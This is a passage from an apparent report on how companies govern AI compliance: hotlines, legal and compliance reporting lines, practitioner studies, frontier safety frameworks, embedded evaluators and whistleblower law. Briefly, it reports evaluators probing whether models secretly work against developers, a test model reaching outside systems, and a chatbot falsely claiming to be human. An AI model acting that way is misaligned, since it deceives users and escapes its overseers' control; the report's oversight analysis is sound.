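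Fewer lawsuits may not mean fewer violations. Edelman's research suggests that lawsuits could also fall because American courts came to treat complaint procedures as evidence in the employer's favour. An employee who has used the hotline and received a polite answer may have a weaker case, or may give up. The company would then save money on settlements without changing how anyone behaves.

A study of government records comes closer to measuring conduct. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) followed companies after employees had made allegations against them to the American government. Misreporting in their accounts fell significantly relative to other companies, and the effect lasted at least two years. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between companies, but employees are most likely to complain when things are unusually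 bad, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The study also concerns complaints to a government, which a company can't quietly close as it might an internal complaint.

### How early a hotline can help

Hotlines usually catch problems late. Soltes cites figures from an association of fraud examiners showing that frauds discovered through tips had typically lasted 17 months, compared with 24 months for those found by outside auditors. Even 17 months is far too slow for a release review. An engineer could call a hotline before a launch if she recognised the violation and thought the company would listen. But hotlines are more useful for exposing reviews that managers have ignored or manipulated than for replacing the review process.

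Hotlines may also work least well in companies like the leading AI developers. Stubben and Welch found that fast-growing companies and those with weak internal controls were less likely to use their hotlines actively, according to Internal Auditor's *Whistleblower Hotlines*. In NAVEX Global's figures, the computer industry had 5.6 reports per 1,000 employees, compared with 26 at utilities. Computer companies may have less misconduct to report, or their staff may raise problems elsewhere, such as in a team chat, and a board can't tell which from a low count.

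### Should compliance be part of the legal department?

Some companies place the compliance function under the general counsel, their chief lawyer, while others give it a separate head with direct access to the board. One argument for placing it under the general counsel, made earlier for central lawyers, is that lawyers know the law and can give every product team the same answer. The general counsel also usually has the chief executive's attention, which a small separate team may lack. And because the law often protects confidential conversations with lawyers, staff may discuss a suspected violation more frankly.

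The argument for separating compliance from legal is that lawyers also have to defend the company. Suppose testing shows that the retailer's chatbot claimed to be human in three of 200 attempts. The general counsel may reasonably ask whether the company could defend that result and may prefer to keep written discussion of it brief. A compliance officer needs a clear record of the failure, the name of the person who will fix it and a new test before release. If the officer reports to the general counsel, the general counsel may put the company's legal defense ahead of those needs, and the board may hear only the lawyer's version.

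None of the studies of banks, compliance systems or hotlines described here isolates the effect of separating the two departments. Ellul and Yerramilli treated a chief compliance officer as equivalent to a chief risk officer if the job covered the whole company, but didn't record whether that person worked under the general counsel. The nearest evidence is the comparison of reporting lines by Aebi and colleagues. It supports direct access to the board but concerns risk officers, and only 13 banks had either of the two reporting lines.

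A simple comparison of companies could not easily show whether separating the departments reduces violations, because companies may separate them out of a commitment to compliance or because a scandal forced them to. A better test would follow companies that a regulator ordered to separate the departments, alongside similar companies that received no such order, and count the violations that outsiders found in each group.

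A company can get some of the benefits of both arrangements. It can keep compliance staff close to the lawyers who interpret the rules, but let the head of compliance meet the board without the general counsel present. It can also require the board's agreement before anyone dismisses that person or cuts their pay.

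## Interviews, surveys and workshops with AI teams

Many people who build AI products now have tests, checklists and specialist colleagues that few had in 2019. But the staff who find a problem seldom have the power to delay a launch over it. People who do this work say they are most likely to persuade a product team by arguing that the law requires a change.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from asking people about their jobs, so, like the privacy interviews, it can't show how many violations a team catches.

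### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of responsible AI work, meaning work inside companies on the fairness, safety, privacy and transparency of AI systems. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. The interview studies had an average of 27 participants. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment.

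Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so most of them were reviewing studies of their own industry. All nine had published studies of this kind, which means they know the field well but were also judging research they had helped to write. Their search ended in August 2025, before California's AI safety law took effect and a year before the AI Act's transparency duties did, so the review can't show whether those laws changed anything. Most of the studies they reviewed concern older predictive systems, such as those that score loan applicants, rather than chatbots.

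In studies published up to 2022, many developers had never thought of fairness or transparency as part of their work. If anyone tested a model for bias, it was often because one employee cared or because the company had been embarrassed in public. From 2023 onwards, more studies describe regular tests and jobs devoted to responsible AI. Some employees had performance targets that included documentation. Data scientists and product managers had begun adapting fairness checklists to their own projects, though they had rarely used them in their daily work a few years earlier.

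Some of this apparent progress may come from researchers interviewing different people each time. In one study in the review, Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, but that doesn't necessarily mean they acted on it.

More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The people doing it often had to work within the product team's schedule and budget. In two studies from 2024 and 2025, they had time for only a superficial bias check. Leaders often resisted when employees proposed work that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups found it especially hard to spare the time.

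The figure of 120 is a count of papers that mention the problem, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies have it. Deng and colleagues also give "more than 120" as the number of papers that found a lack of expertise and training. People who agree to an interview about obstacles will usually name some. Still, researchers have heard the complaint about priorities from different groups since 2019, so it probably doesn't depend on how any one research team chose its interviewees.

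More than 100 of the studies report that guidelines, policies and tools were too abstract to use. Product managers and compliance staff often felt unprepared to explain governance goals in terms engineers could implement.

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and de Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners in 23 countries and found that teams handled fairness inconsistently and often gave it low priority. The paper gives the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants "fairly regardless of their financial background". An engineer can't test this as written, because "fairly" could mean equal approval rates in every group or equal error rates, and a team often can't achieve both. If the requirement doesn't specify which, whoever writes the test has to choose.

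A few of the 161 studies in the review looked at finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply. Companies in these sectors often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. This is symbolic compliance in Edelman's sense. Deng and colleagues worry that it may be spreading as companies add responsible AI committees and paperwork.

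### From the AI Act to project tickets

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) traces a set of legal requirements to a product team's task list. Jarvers was the AI governance officer at the company they studied, a start-up that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. The company had about ten people in development and related roles. Papakyriakopoulos, an academic with no connection to the company, supervised the research.

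The start-up was unusually well prepared. It already held international certificates for information security and AI management, and its leaders had chosen to get ready for the AI Act early. Twelve of the 14 requirements in the study came from the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which don't cover the company's current products.

Jarvers condensed the articles of the Act that matter most to developers into the 14 requirements, drawing on earlier advice from legal scholars. He left out duties that fall on company leaders or outside assessors. The chief technology officer then checked that the list suited the company's work.

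In November 2025, eight employees worked on the requirements in a 90-minute workshop, which was as much time as the leadership would pay for. They were three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner. Jarvers added the workshop to a strategy meeting that had already brought remote staff to headquarters. The employees split into three small groups and wrote down what they already did about each requirement and what else they could do. They then plotted the ideas by impact and effort.

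Afterwards, the two researchers turned the ideas into specific tasks, and Jarvers worked out a 12-month plan with the chief technology officer. The tasks went into the software the developers already used to manage projects. A legal requirement listed there still competes with new features for the developers' time, but they can at least see it and tell whether it is finished.

### Three reactions to a legal requirement

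The employees already met some of the requirements and already wanted to do the work that others called for. They saw the rest as paperwork with little connection to the product. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos followed one requirement of each kind for eight weeks.

| Requirement | Employees' reaction | First task | Working hours | Company's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Already wanted it | Install a tool that records what the AI does | 32 | Partly met |
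| AI disclosure | Already did it | Check the chatbot's screen and file a record | 2 | Met |
| Technical documentation | Saw little use for it | Draw diagrams of the system | 8 | Incomplete |

Logging appealed to the developers because customers' descriptions of errors were often too vague to act on. With a record of each step, an AI engineer said, "we can trace exactly what happened". But the installation ran into trouble on the first day, and the chief technology officer allowed only one more day because a delivery to a customer was due. The two developers finished in time, but if they had needed longer, even a task they wanted to do might have had to wait. The tool recorded which customer organisation had used the system but not which person, although for certain high-risk systems the Act requires a record of the people who verified a result.

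The disclosure requirement was Article 50(1), which also applies to the retailer's chatbot. The company found that its chatbot had a name like a well-known AI product's, a familiar AI icon and an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes. It concluded that it already complied and changed nothing. That conclusion may be right, but Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos don't describe anyone asking the chatbot whether it was human, and the European Commission's guidelines, published several months later, call for a truthful answer to that question. The retailer's tester also checked what the chatbot displayed, and he recorded a pass when he found the badge.

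For the technical documentation, Jarvers interviewed three developers and drew diagrams with them showing how the system's parts fit together. The developers thought the diagrams had "negligible" value beyond compliance and worried about keeping them up to date. The European Commission hadn't yet published the simplified form it must provide for small companies, so some of the work might have to be redone. On the workshop's chart, documentation, risk management and data governance were all in the high-effort, low-impact corner, labelled "Money Pit".

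Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers take a requirement seriously when they can see how it helps users or their own work. If it seems to help only auditors, they are likely to treat it as a formality. This is useful to know when presenting a legal requirement to engineers, but it is a poor way to decide which requirements matter. Developers gain little from a diagram of a system they already know, while an independent reviewer might not understand the system without one. Similarly, in the bank studies, a new loan officer could check only what the previous one had left on record. A company that let its developers set the priorities could therefore neglect the records that outsiders need to check their work.

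### What 90 minutes could change

Some employees left the workshop with a better opinion of governance. One now saw it "less like a necessary evil", and another hadn't realised how many of the legal requirements were in the team's own interest. Four wanted developers and the governance officer to make decisions together, and two wanted developers to help carry them out. Yet seven of the eight agreed afterwards that governance requirements competed with product improvements for limited time and resources.

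The survey form asked for respondents' names, and the colleague who ran the workshop was also responsible for governance, so some of the praise may have been politeness. The complaint about time is more believable because it was the less polite answer.

Jarvers still had to interpret the law, and he kept final responsibility for compliance. Even after he had simplified the requirements, one participant said they "could mean everything and nothing". If he had misread an article of the law, the developers might have built the wrong thing, and nothing in the workshop would have revealed the mistake. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos acknowledge that the method doesn't guarantee that a team's ideas satisfy the law.

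The study also did not measure compliance, so it is unknown whether the product now breaks fewer rules. The verdicts in the table are the company's own, and there was no similar team without a workshop for comparison. The study does show that an officer can get legal requirements into a developers' task list with little work. The workshop took 12 hours of employees' time and the first three tasks took 42, not counting Jarvers's preparation.

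*Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (Schrader, Schön and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a written guide. It turns parts of the Act into 12 short rules that a software team could add to its existing meetings and checklists, such as the "definition of done", a list of conditions that work must meet before the team calls it finished. Eleven practitioners rated the rules and discussed them in interviews in late 2025.

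They gave their highest ratings to regular human review of an AI system's output. They were less sure that teams could document how AI had influenced their work, or that a team's regular review of its own working methods was the place to discuss changes in the law. Like the start-up, they supported checking the product more than keeping records about it.

The practitioners also rejected leaving AI compliance to a compliance officer or any other single role. But one manager argued that regulatory questions "require organizational coordination rather than team-internal self-regulation". The manager has a point, since separate teams may read the same rule differently. A company can have one office interpret a rule and still share responsibility for carrying it out.

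This study is weaker evidence about frontline staff than its subject suggests, because most of the 11 participants were managers, coaches or consultants, and only one had the job title of software developer. They also judged the rules before any team had tried them. Participants from heavily regulated industries didn't find the rules easier to adopt, so experience with regulation may make people aware of a duty without helping them meet it. Schrader and colleagues mention an earlier study of three German organisations, in which employees got around AI policies to keep working quickly.

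### Ethics staff who don't control the product

Some companies employ specialists whose whole job is to raise such problems. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people, mostly engineers, product managers and researchers, who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies based in the United States. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, before any of the AI laws described earlier applied.

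Ahlawat and colleagues asked whether these specialists had set up regular procedures and whether those procedures changed any products. The specialists had made progress on procedures but had much less control over what product teams did with the results.

At a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist who joined a major project three months before launch remembered the message as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think". The specialists found it easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed, because measuring rarely interferes with a product team's plans. One engineer, whose team had added a fairness measure to the system its company used to test new features, said, "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another."

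In another case, an ethics team wanted a generative AI product to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers. The product team saw the feature as an exciting selling point and kept it, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Staff at different companies also said that some faults that made the news after a launch were already known inside the company. Better testing wouldn't have helped in these cases, because the company knew about the fault and released the product anyway.

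Legal arguments worked best. One participant said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". The specialists also got results when they could present a problem as poor product quality, or when a public scandal had already frightened the company.

The drawback was that problems without legal risk got little attention. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix would hurt the product and there was no apparent legal risk, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Some teams had moved so much of their effort to legal compliance that they had little left for making AI decisions easier to explain. A company that relies on its lawyers to enforce safety requirements may therefore do less about harms that no law covers yet.

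Release reviews gave the specialists more influence. At companies with more established procedures, products had to pass several checks, and legal and policy staff flagged the riskiest products. Senior leaders sometimes read the documents closely enough to question whether a team had picked only its best results. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and schedule others for later versions. But when reviewers and the product team disagreed, the product team usually made the final decision.

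These interviews give only the specialists' side. The researchers chose not to recruit legal or policy staff, and many of the specialists said they knew little about how product teams made their final decisions. A product manager might have remembered the same dispute as a reasonable compromise.

The interviews are also more than three years old. Since then, procedures seem to have spread further than the power to enforce them. In the 161-study review, research from 2024 and 2025 describes more dedicated jobs, and some companies that require an AI tool to meet a risk threshold before deployment. But internal review boards were still fairly rare and often had no clear authority. Boufaied and colleagues still heard in 2025 that fairness gave way to other goals.

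### Who is in charge of AI governance

Professional bodies have tried to find out which department runs AI governance, the policies and checks that control how a company builds and uses AI. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by the privacy association IAPP and the company Credo AI, found that 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. Privacy, legal, security, IT and product staff all took part, often through committees. Treasury & Risk (2025) reports that 49% of participants said people in their organisation didn't understand their AI compliance obligations well enough.

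Ashley Casovan, who runs the association's AI Governance Center, told the trade publication AdExchanger that no standard arrangement has emerged yet.

An earlier edition, IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report*, drew on a survey from spring 2024. Where the privacy department had the main responsibility, 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the AI Act, significantly more than elsewhere. This is weak evidence for giving the job to the privacy department. The Act wasn't yet in force, so respondents were making predictions, and IAPP, as an association of privacy professionals, is likely to have reached people who were rating their own department.

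Privacy staff may not have time for the extra work either. According to IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report* (2024), more than 80% of privacy professionals had taken on duties beyond privacy. ISACA (2026), an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, found that the median privacy team had five people, down from eight the year before. Its survey covered more than 1,800 privacy professionals, but different people may have answered each year, so the true fall could be smaller. If a company makes a shrinking team formally responsible for AI as well, perhaps nobody on the team will have time to attend design meetings.

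In August and September 2024, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer surveyed 414 individuals in 43 countries for *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (2025), whereas the association surveys mostly describe departments. Respondents included managers, developers, testers and security staff. Product managers and requirements analysts, who specify what a system must do, often led risk assessments. Developers were more likely to examine the model's outputs. Security and privacy staff mostly relied on encryption and access controls, much like the engineers in Waldman's interviews who equated privacy with security.

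This division of work is reasonable, but it means the person who rates the risk may not have seen the outputs. A product manager could honestly describe the retailer's chatbot as low-risk because the developer who saw it claim to be human had reported the answer only as a bug.

Other interviews suggest that staff outside the technical teams may not feel responsible at all. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), compliance teams were often cut off from operational work, which limited their oversight, and participants disagreed about who was responsible for making an AI system trustworthy. Technical staff talked about weaknesses in the system, while staff in areas such as marketing and business development tended to think that outside suppliers or the compliance department were accountable. The retailer's marketing employee, who could undo the AI disclosure by making the chatbot sound warmer,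 might well have agreed.

### What stays with the lawyers

In these studies, developers, product managers and ethics specialists do much of the practical work on AI rules, including most of the testing, so legal departments don't keep the rules to themselves. Legal and governance staff still tend to decide what the law means. A warning can also carry more weight when it comes from a lawyer than from an ethics specialist. The product team usually keeps control of the launch date.

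A requirement can reach the right engineers and still fail to change the product. An ethics specialist with no authority may have a test result that the lawyer who could make executives listen has never seen. Companies have hired people to carry information between the two groups, but many of them have too little time or depend on the product teams' goodwill.

The evidence about lawyers is mostly second-hand. For example, the claim that a lawyer can overrule any executive comes from one person on an ethics team. Lawyers themselves might have described how rarely they used that power, or how often they heard about a product too late. Deng and colleagues list legal teams, compliance officers and product managers among the groups that researchers have studied too little.

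For the retailer, the easiest improvement would be to send the tester's results to the lawyer before the release review. Three false answers in 200 attempts look like a minor bug on the product team's list. If the lawyer adds a note that each one may breach Article 50(1), the product manager will find it much harder to launch without a fix. But a general counsel worried about future lawsuits may discourage the lawyer from putting that in writing. The note would also have little effect if the tester had found something harmful but legal, such as a chatbot that talks lonely customers into buying things they don't need.

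## Company documents: who can stop an AI release

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta have all published safety frameworks. In each one, company staff test a model and report on it, and senior executives or an internal council decide whether to release it. OpenAI also lets a committee of its board delay a release. Outside evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, but none of the published terms gives them the power to stop a release.

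A framework shows how a company intends to make decisions, much as a fish processor's HACCP plan showed how it intended to control a hazard. It covers only a small part of what product teams do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, deals with catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons, and Anthropic has other policies for other harms. A chatbot that denied being an AI could break Article 50(1) without coming near any threshold in these frameworks.

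### The release decision on paper

| Company and date | Tests and risk assessment | Who recommends | Who decides | Who outside the product team can refuse | How staff report a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Own staff | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | A board committee can delay a major release | Internal policy on raising concerns |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since rewritten) | Own staff, with outside comments | Staff who write the report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Anonymous notice to that officer |
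| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Own staff | Not specified | Internal safety and compliance councils | The councils | Not specified |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Own staff, with outside experts where needed | Staff who write the assessment | Executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | The same executives | Existing channels, with an anonymous option |
| Meta, February 2025 | Own staff, with outside experts where needed | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |

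Several of these documents are old by this field's standards. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, and OpenAI was preparing a new framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from several parts of the company. OpenAI says the group's recommendations range from approval to a request for more tests or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject them. The group therefore has less power than the risk managers at Berg's mortgage bank, whose approval a loan officer needed to grant a risky loan.

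The board's Safety and Security Committee comes closer to having that power. In an update for the 2025 Paris summit on AI, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved its safety concerns. But a board committee usually learns about a product from the managers who want to release it. Branch managers at the bank Agarwal and Ben-David studied relied on loan officers for information in the same way, and the managers approved too many bad loans.

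### One document for the law and another for the work

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices the law does not require. Anthropic also keeps its own policy separate from the documents it writes to comply with laws such as SB 53.

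There are good reasons for keeping the two documents separate. The law's definition of a catastrophe may not match the company's, and a safety team shouldn't have to rewrite its tests whenever a legislature amends a statute. But the separation could widen the gap between the legal department and the people who build the product, because lawyers would watch the document that a state can enforce while engineers worked from the other one. If managers relaxed a voluntary safeguard that appeared only in the engineers' document, the lawyers might have no reason to object.

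### From a promise to pause to a published argument

In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach a more dangerous level and the company couldn't put the matching safeguards in place. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, recounts this in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A safety reviewer could point to that commitment when arguing with a product team.

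Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". OpenAI's framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

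Anthropic replaced the old commitment with published safety goals, which it grades itself on, and risk reports that explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. It later clarified that it can still pause whenever it sees fit. Management makes that decision without the limits the old commitment imposed.

The old promise was also less firm than it looked, because the company itself decided whether a model had reached the next level. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

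Applying Anthropic's current threshold for automated research takes considerable judgement. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible major cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in an ordinary year, for a ninefold increase overall. A doubled pace would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). To apply this second test, reviewers have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and how much of the acceleration came from automation rather than from hiring or more computers, and honest reviewers could easily disagree.

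So it matters who checks the company's answer. Anthropic has given some of this work to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in it. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the reviewers it picks. This makes it harder for managers to choose a friendly reviewer, though the power to request a review is weaker than the power to refuse a release.

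### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta declined. Its safety chapter asks a developer to assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks:

- Oversight belongs with the board or another independent body, for example a risk committee.
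- Ownership belongs with the executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research or of product.
- Support and monitoring belongs with at least one executive who doesn't also run research or product development.
- Assurance, meaning a check on whether the whole system works, belongs with internal audit or an outside assessor.

A company can divide the work differently, but under the code, a company that follows this pattern is presumed to have met the requirement. The pattern is close to the three lines model, with a board above the three lines.

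OpenAI's board committee fits the code's first item well. The third item is harder for AI developers to meet, because the people who understand a new model best often lead the research. In October 2024, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Kaplan could follow technical disputes that an ordinary compliance officer could not. But someone in his position may also want the research to succeed, and the third item is meant to avoid that conflict.

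The code doesn't require the company to give the separate executive a veto. It allows developers to go ahead only if they have judged the risks acceptable, but the company decides whose judgement counts when the head of product and the head of risk disagree. A company could therefore follow the code's whole pattern and still let its chief executive overrule every objection.

Under the code, staff who manage risk should have enough time, money, information and computing power, which none of the frameworks can supply by themselves. The code also treats it as a sign of a healthy culture when anonymous surveys show that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the company's framework. Such a survey would come much closer than an organisation chart to showing whether engineers know the rules.

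### The case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar at GovAI, has argued in two articles that AI developers should borrow risk management from older industries. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* applies the three lines model to AI developers. Schuett expects this to expose risks that each team assumes another is handling. In the retailer's case, an auditor might have noticed that nobody was responsible for what the chatbot said on the phone.

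*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* argues for internal audit in more detail. An auditor who reports to the board could find safety practices that don't work and give directors a more accurate picture of the risks. Schuett also suggests that employees could take concerns to the auditor when they don't trust their own managers.

Schuett acknowledges that audits slow work down, that senior managers can compromise the auditors' independence, and that an audit achieves little if the auditor can't recognise a poor practice. That last problem matters particularly at an AI developer, where an auditor trained in accounting could confirm that a test took place but not judge whether it was any good. Schuett bases the case for internal audit on experience in other industries and doesn't compare AI developers that have it with those that don't.

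An auditor who reviews a system after its launch can't stop the launch either. Microsoft's framework mentions both internal audit and board oversight, but the company's executives still make the release decision.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Until then, independent evaluators had mostly tested models from outside the companies shortly before release, so they learned little about how the companies used their models internally.

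Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company computers, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. The comparison overstates METR's power, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change, and METR has no such authority behind it.

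OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their assignments are narrower:

| Evaluator | Assignment at OpenAI | Staff and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results | One training run in the first phase |
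| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Results mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says OpenAI chose credible evaluators but didn't keep the September promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. The evaluator Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

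### What each company can hold back

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them. OpenAI can ask evaluators to remove confidential information and to delay publication. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's earlier principles for assessors also called for time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. A delay makes sense if the report would teach attackers how to exploit a fault, but it is harder to justify if customers are already using the faulty product and could protect themselves.

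Transluce's terms are the most detailed. It can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish anything it finds about that model. The public may learn least about the models OpenAI has not yet decided to release. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its complete findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, so people with the authority to delay a launch can learn of a serious problem even if the public never does. This is the most direct link between an evaluator and the release decision in any of the published terms.

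Transluce is taking no payment, but it hopes to return for a larger assessment in early 2027, so it has some reason to avoid a quarrel.

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI is stricter about conversations. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organisation's right to explain these limits essential.

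The conversations are also limited. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

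Von Arx's objection matters because much of what goes wrong in product teams is never formally documented. Some of Waldman's engineers had never heard of their companies' privacy checklists, and an evaluator who read only the checklists wouldn't have learned this. An engineer who knows her team skipped a test is also unlikely to mention it if the evaluator must first tell her employer.

### The first reports from METR

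METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. One, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. That is broader than the limited categories it announced in October, so the work may have begun under older terms.

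METR was allowed to tell readers that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. Readers know that some of METR's reasoning is missing, but they can't check it and have to trust METR's judgement. METR itself wrote that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

The second report is better evidence that a reviewer with access to private data can publicly disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it differed on the early warning threshold that Anthropic had been applying to itself, which METR thought those models might already have crossed.

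The review appeared nearly four months after the date it covered. METR may have shared its opinion with Anthropic sooner, but anyone outside the company who wanted to use the review to object to a release would have been too late. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from September 2026, recommends that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate problems. Some releases would still happen between quarterly reports, so the way to escalate problems probably matters more than the publication schedule.

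Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes may not achieve much if the findings "carry little weight in actual decisions". An evaluator who can publish has some influence through bad publicity, but a heavily redacted essay about one developer is much harder for buyers to use than a chicken plant's Salmonella results.

### Employees who report a breach

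An engineer who sees managers ignore a failed test may have to go around them. California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a problem to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, but doesn't have to prove it.

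If an employee sues over retaliation, she first has to show that her report probably contributed to what the company did to her. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway. If she wins, she can recover her legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, as they must in Illinois.

SB 53's weakness is that it gives these special protections only to the same narrow group of employees as the Illinois law, so a product manager who reads an alarming test result may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that manager for reporting what he reasonably believes is a breach of the law. He is less protected if the company has broken no law and he reports only that the product is dangerous. The EU's general whistleblower rules have also covered breaches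 of the AI Act since August 2026.

Company policies can cover more than the statute does. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In February 2026 Anthropic added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally could suit the many engineers who suspect a problem but aren't sure it is theirs to raise, like those in the health app experiment. An outsider could test the channel the way Soltes tested hotlines.

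### Whether the design holds under pressure

The frameworks can't show whether a refusal has ever stopped an executive who wanted to launch. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a test. This shows that the company will sometimes accept a delay, but it paused training rather than a release, and only after an incident. The announcement also doesn't reveal whether a safety reviewer forced the decision or the leadership had already decided to pause.

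A company could publish more without giving away secrets. For each major release, it could state whether the safety reviewers asked for a delay, whether they got it and who decided. Even then, a year without requests for a delay could mean that the product teams had done careful work or that the reviewers had given up asking.

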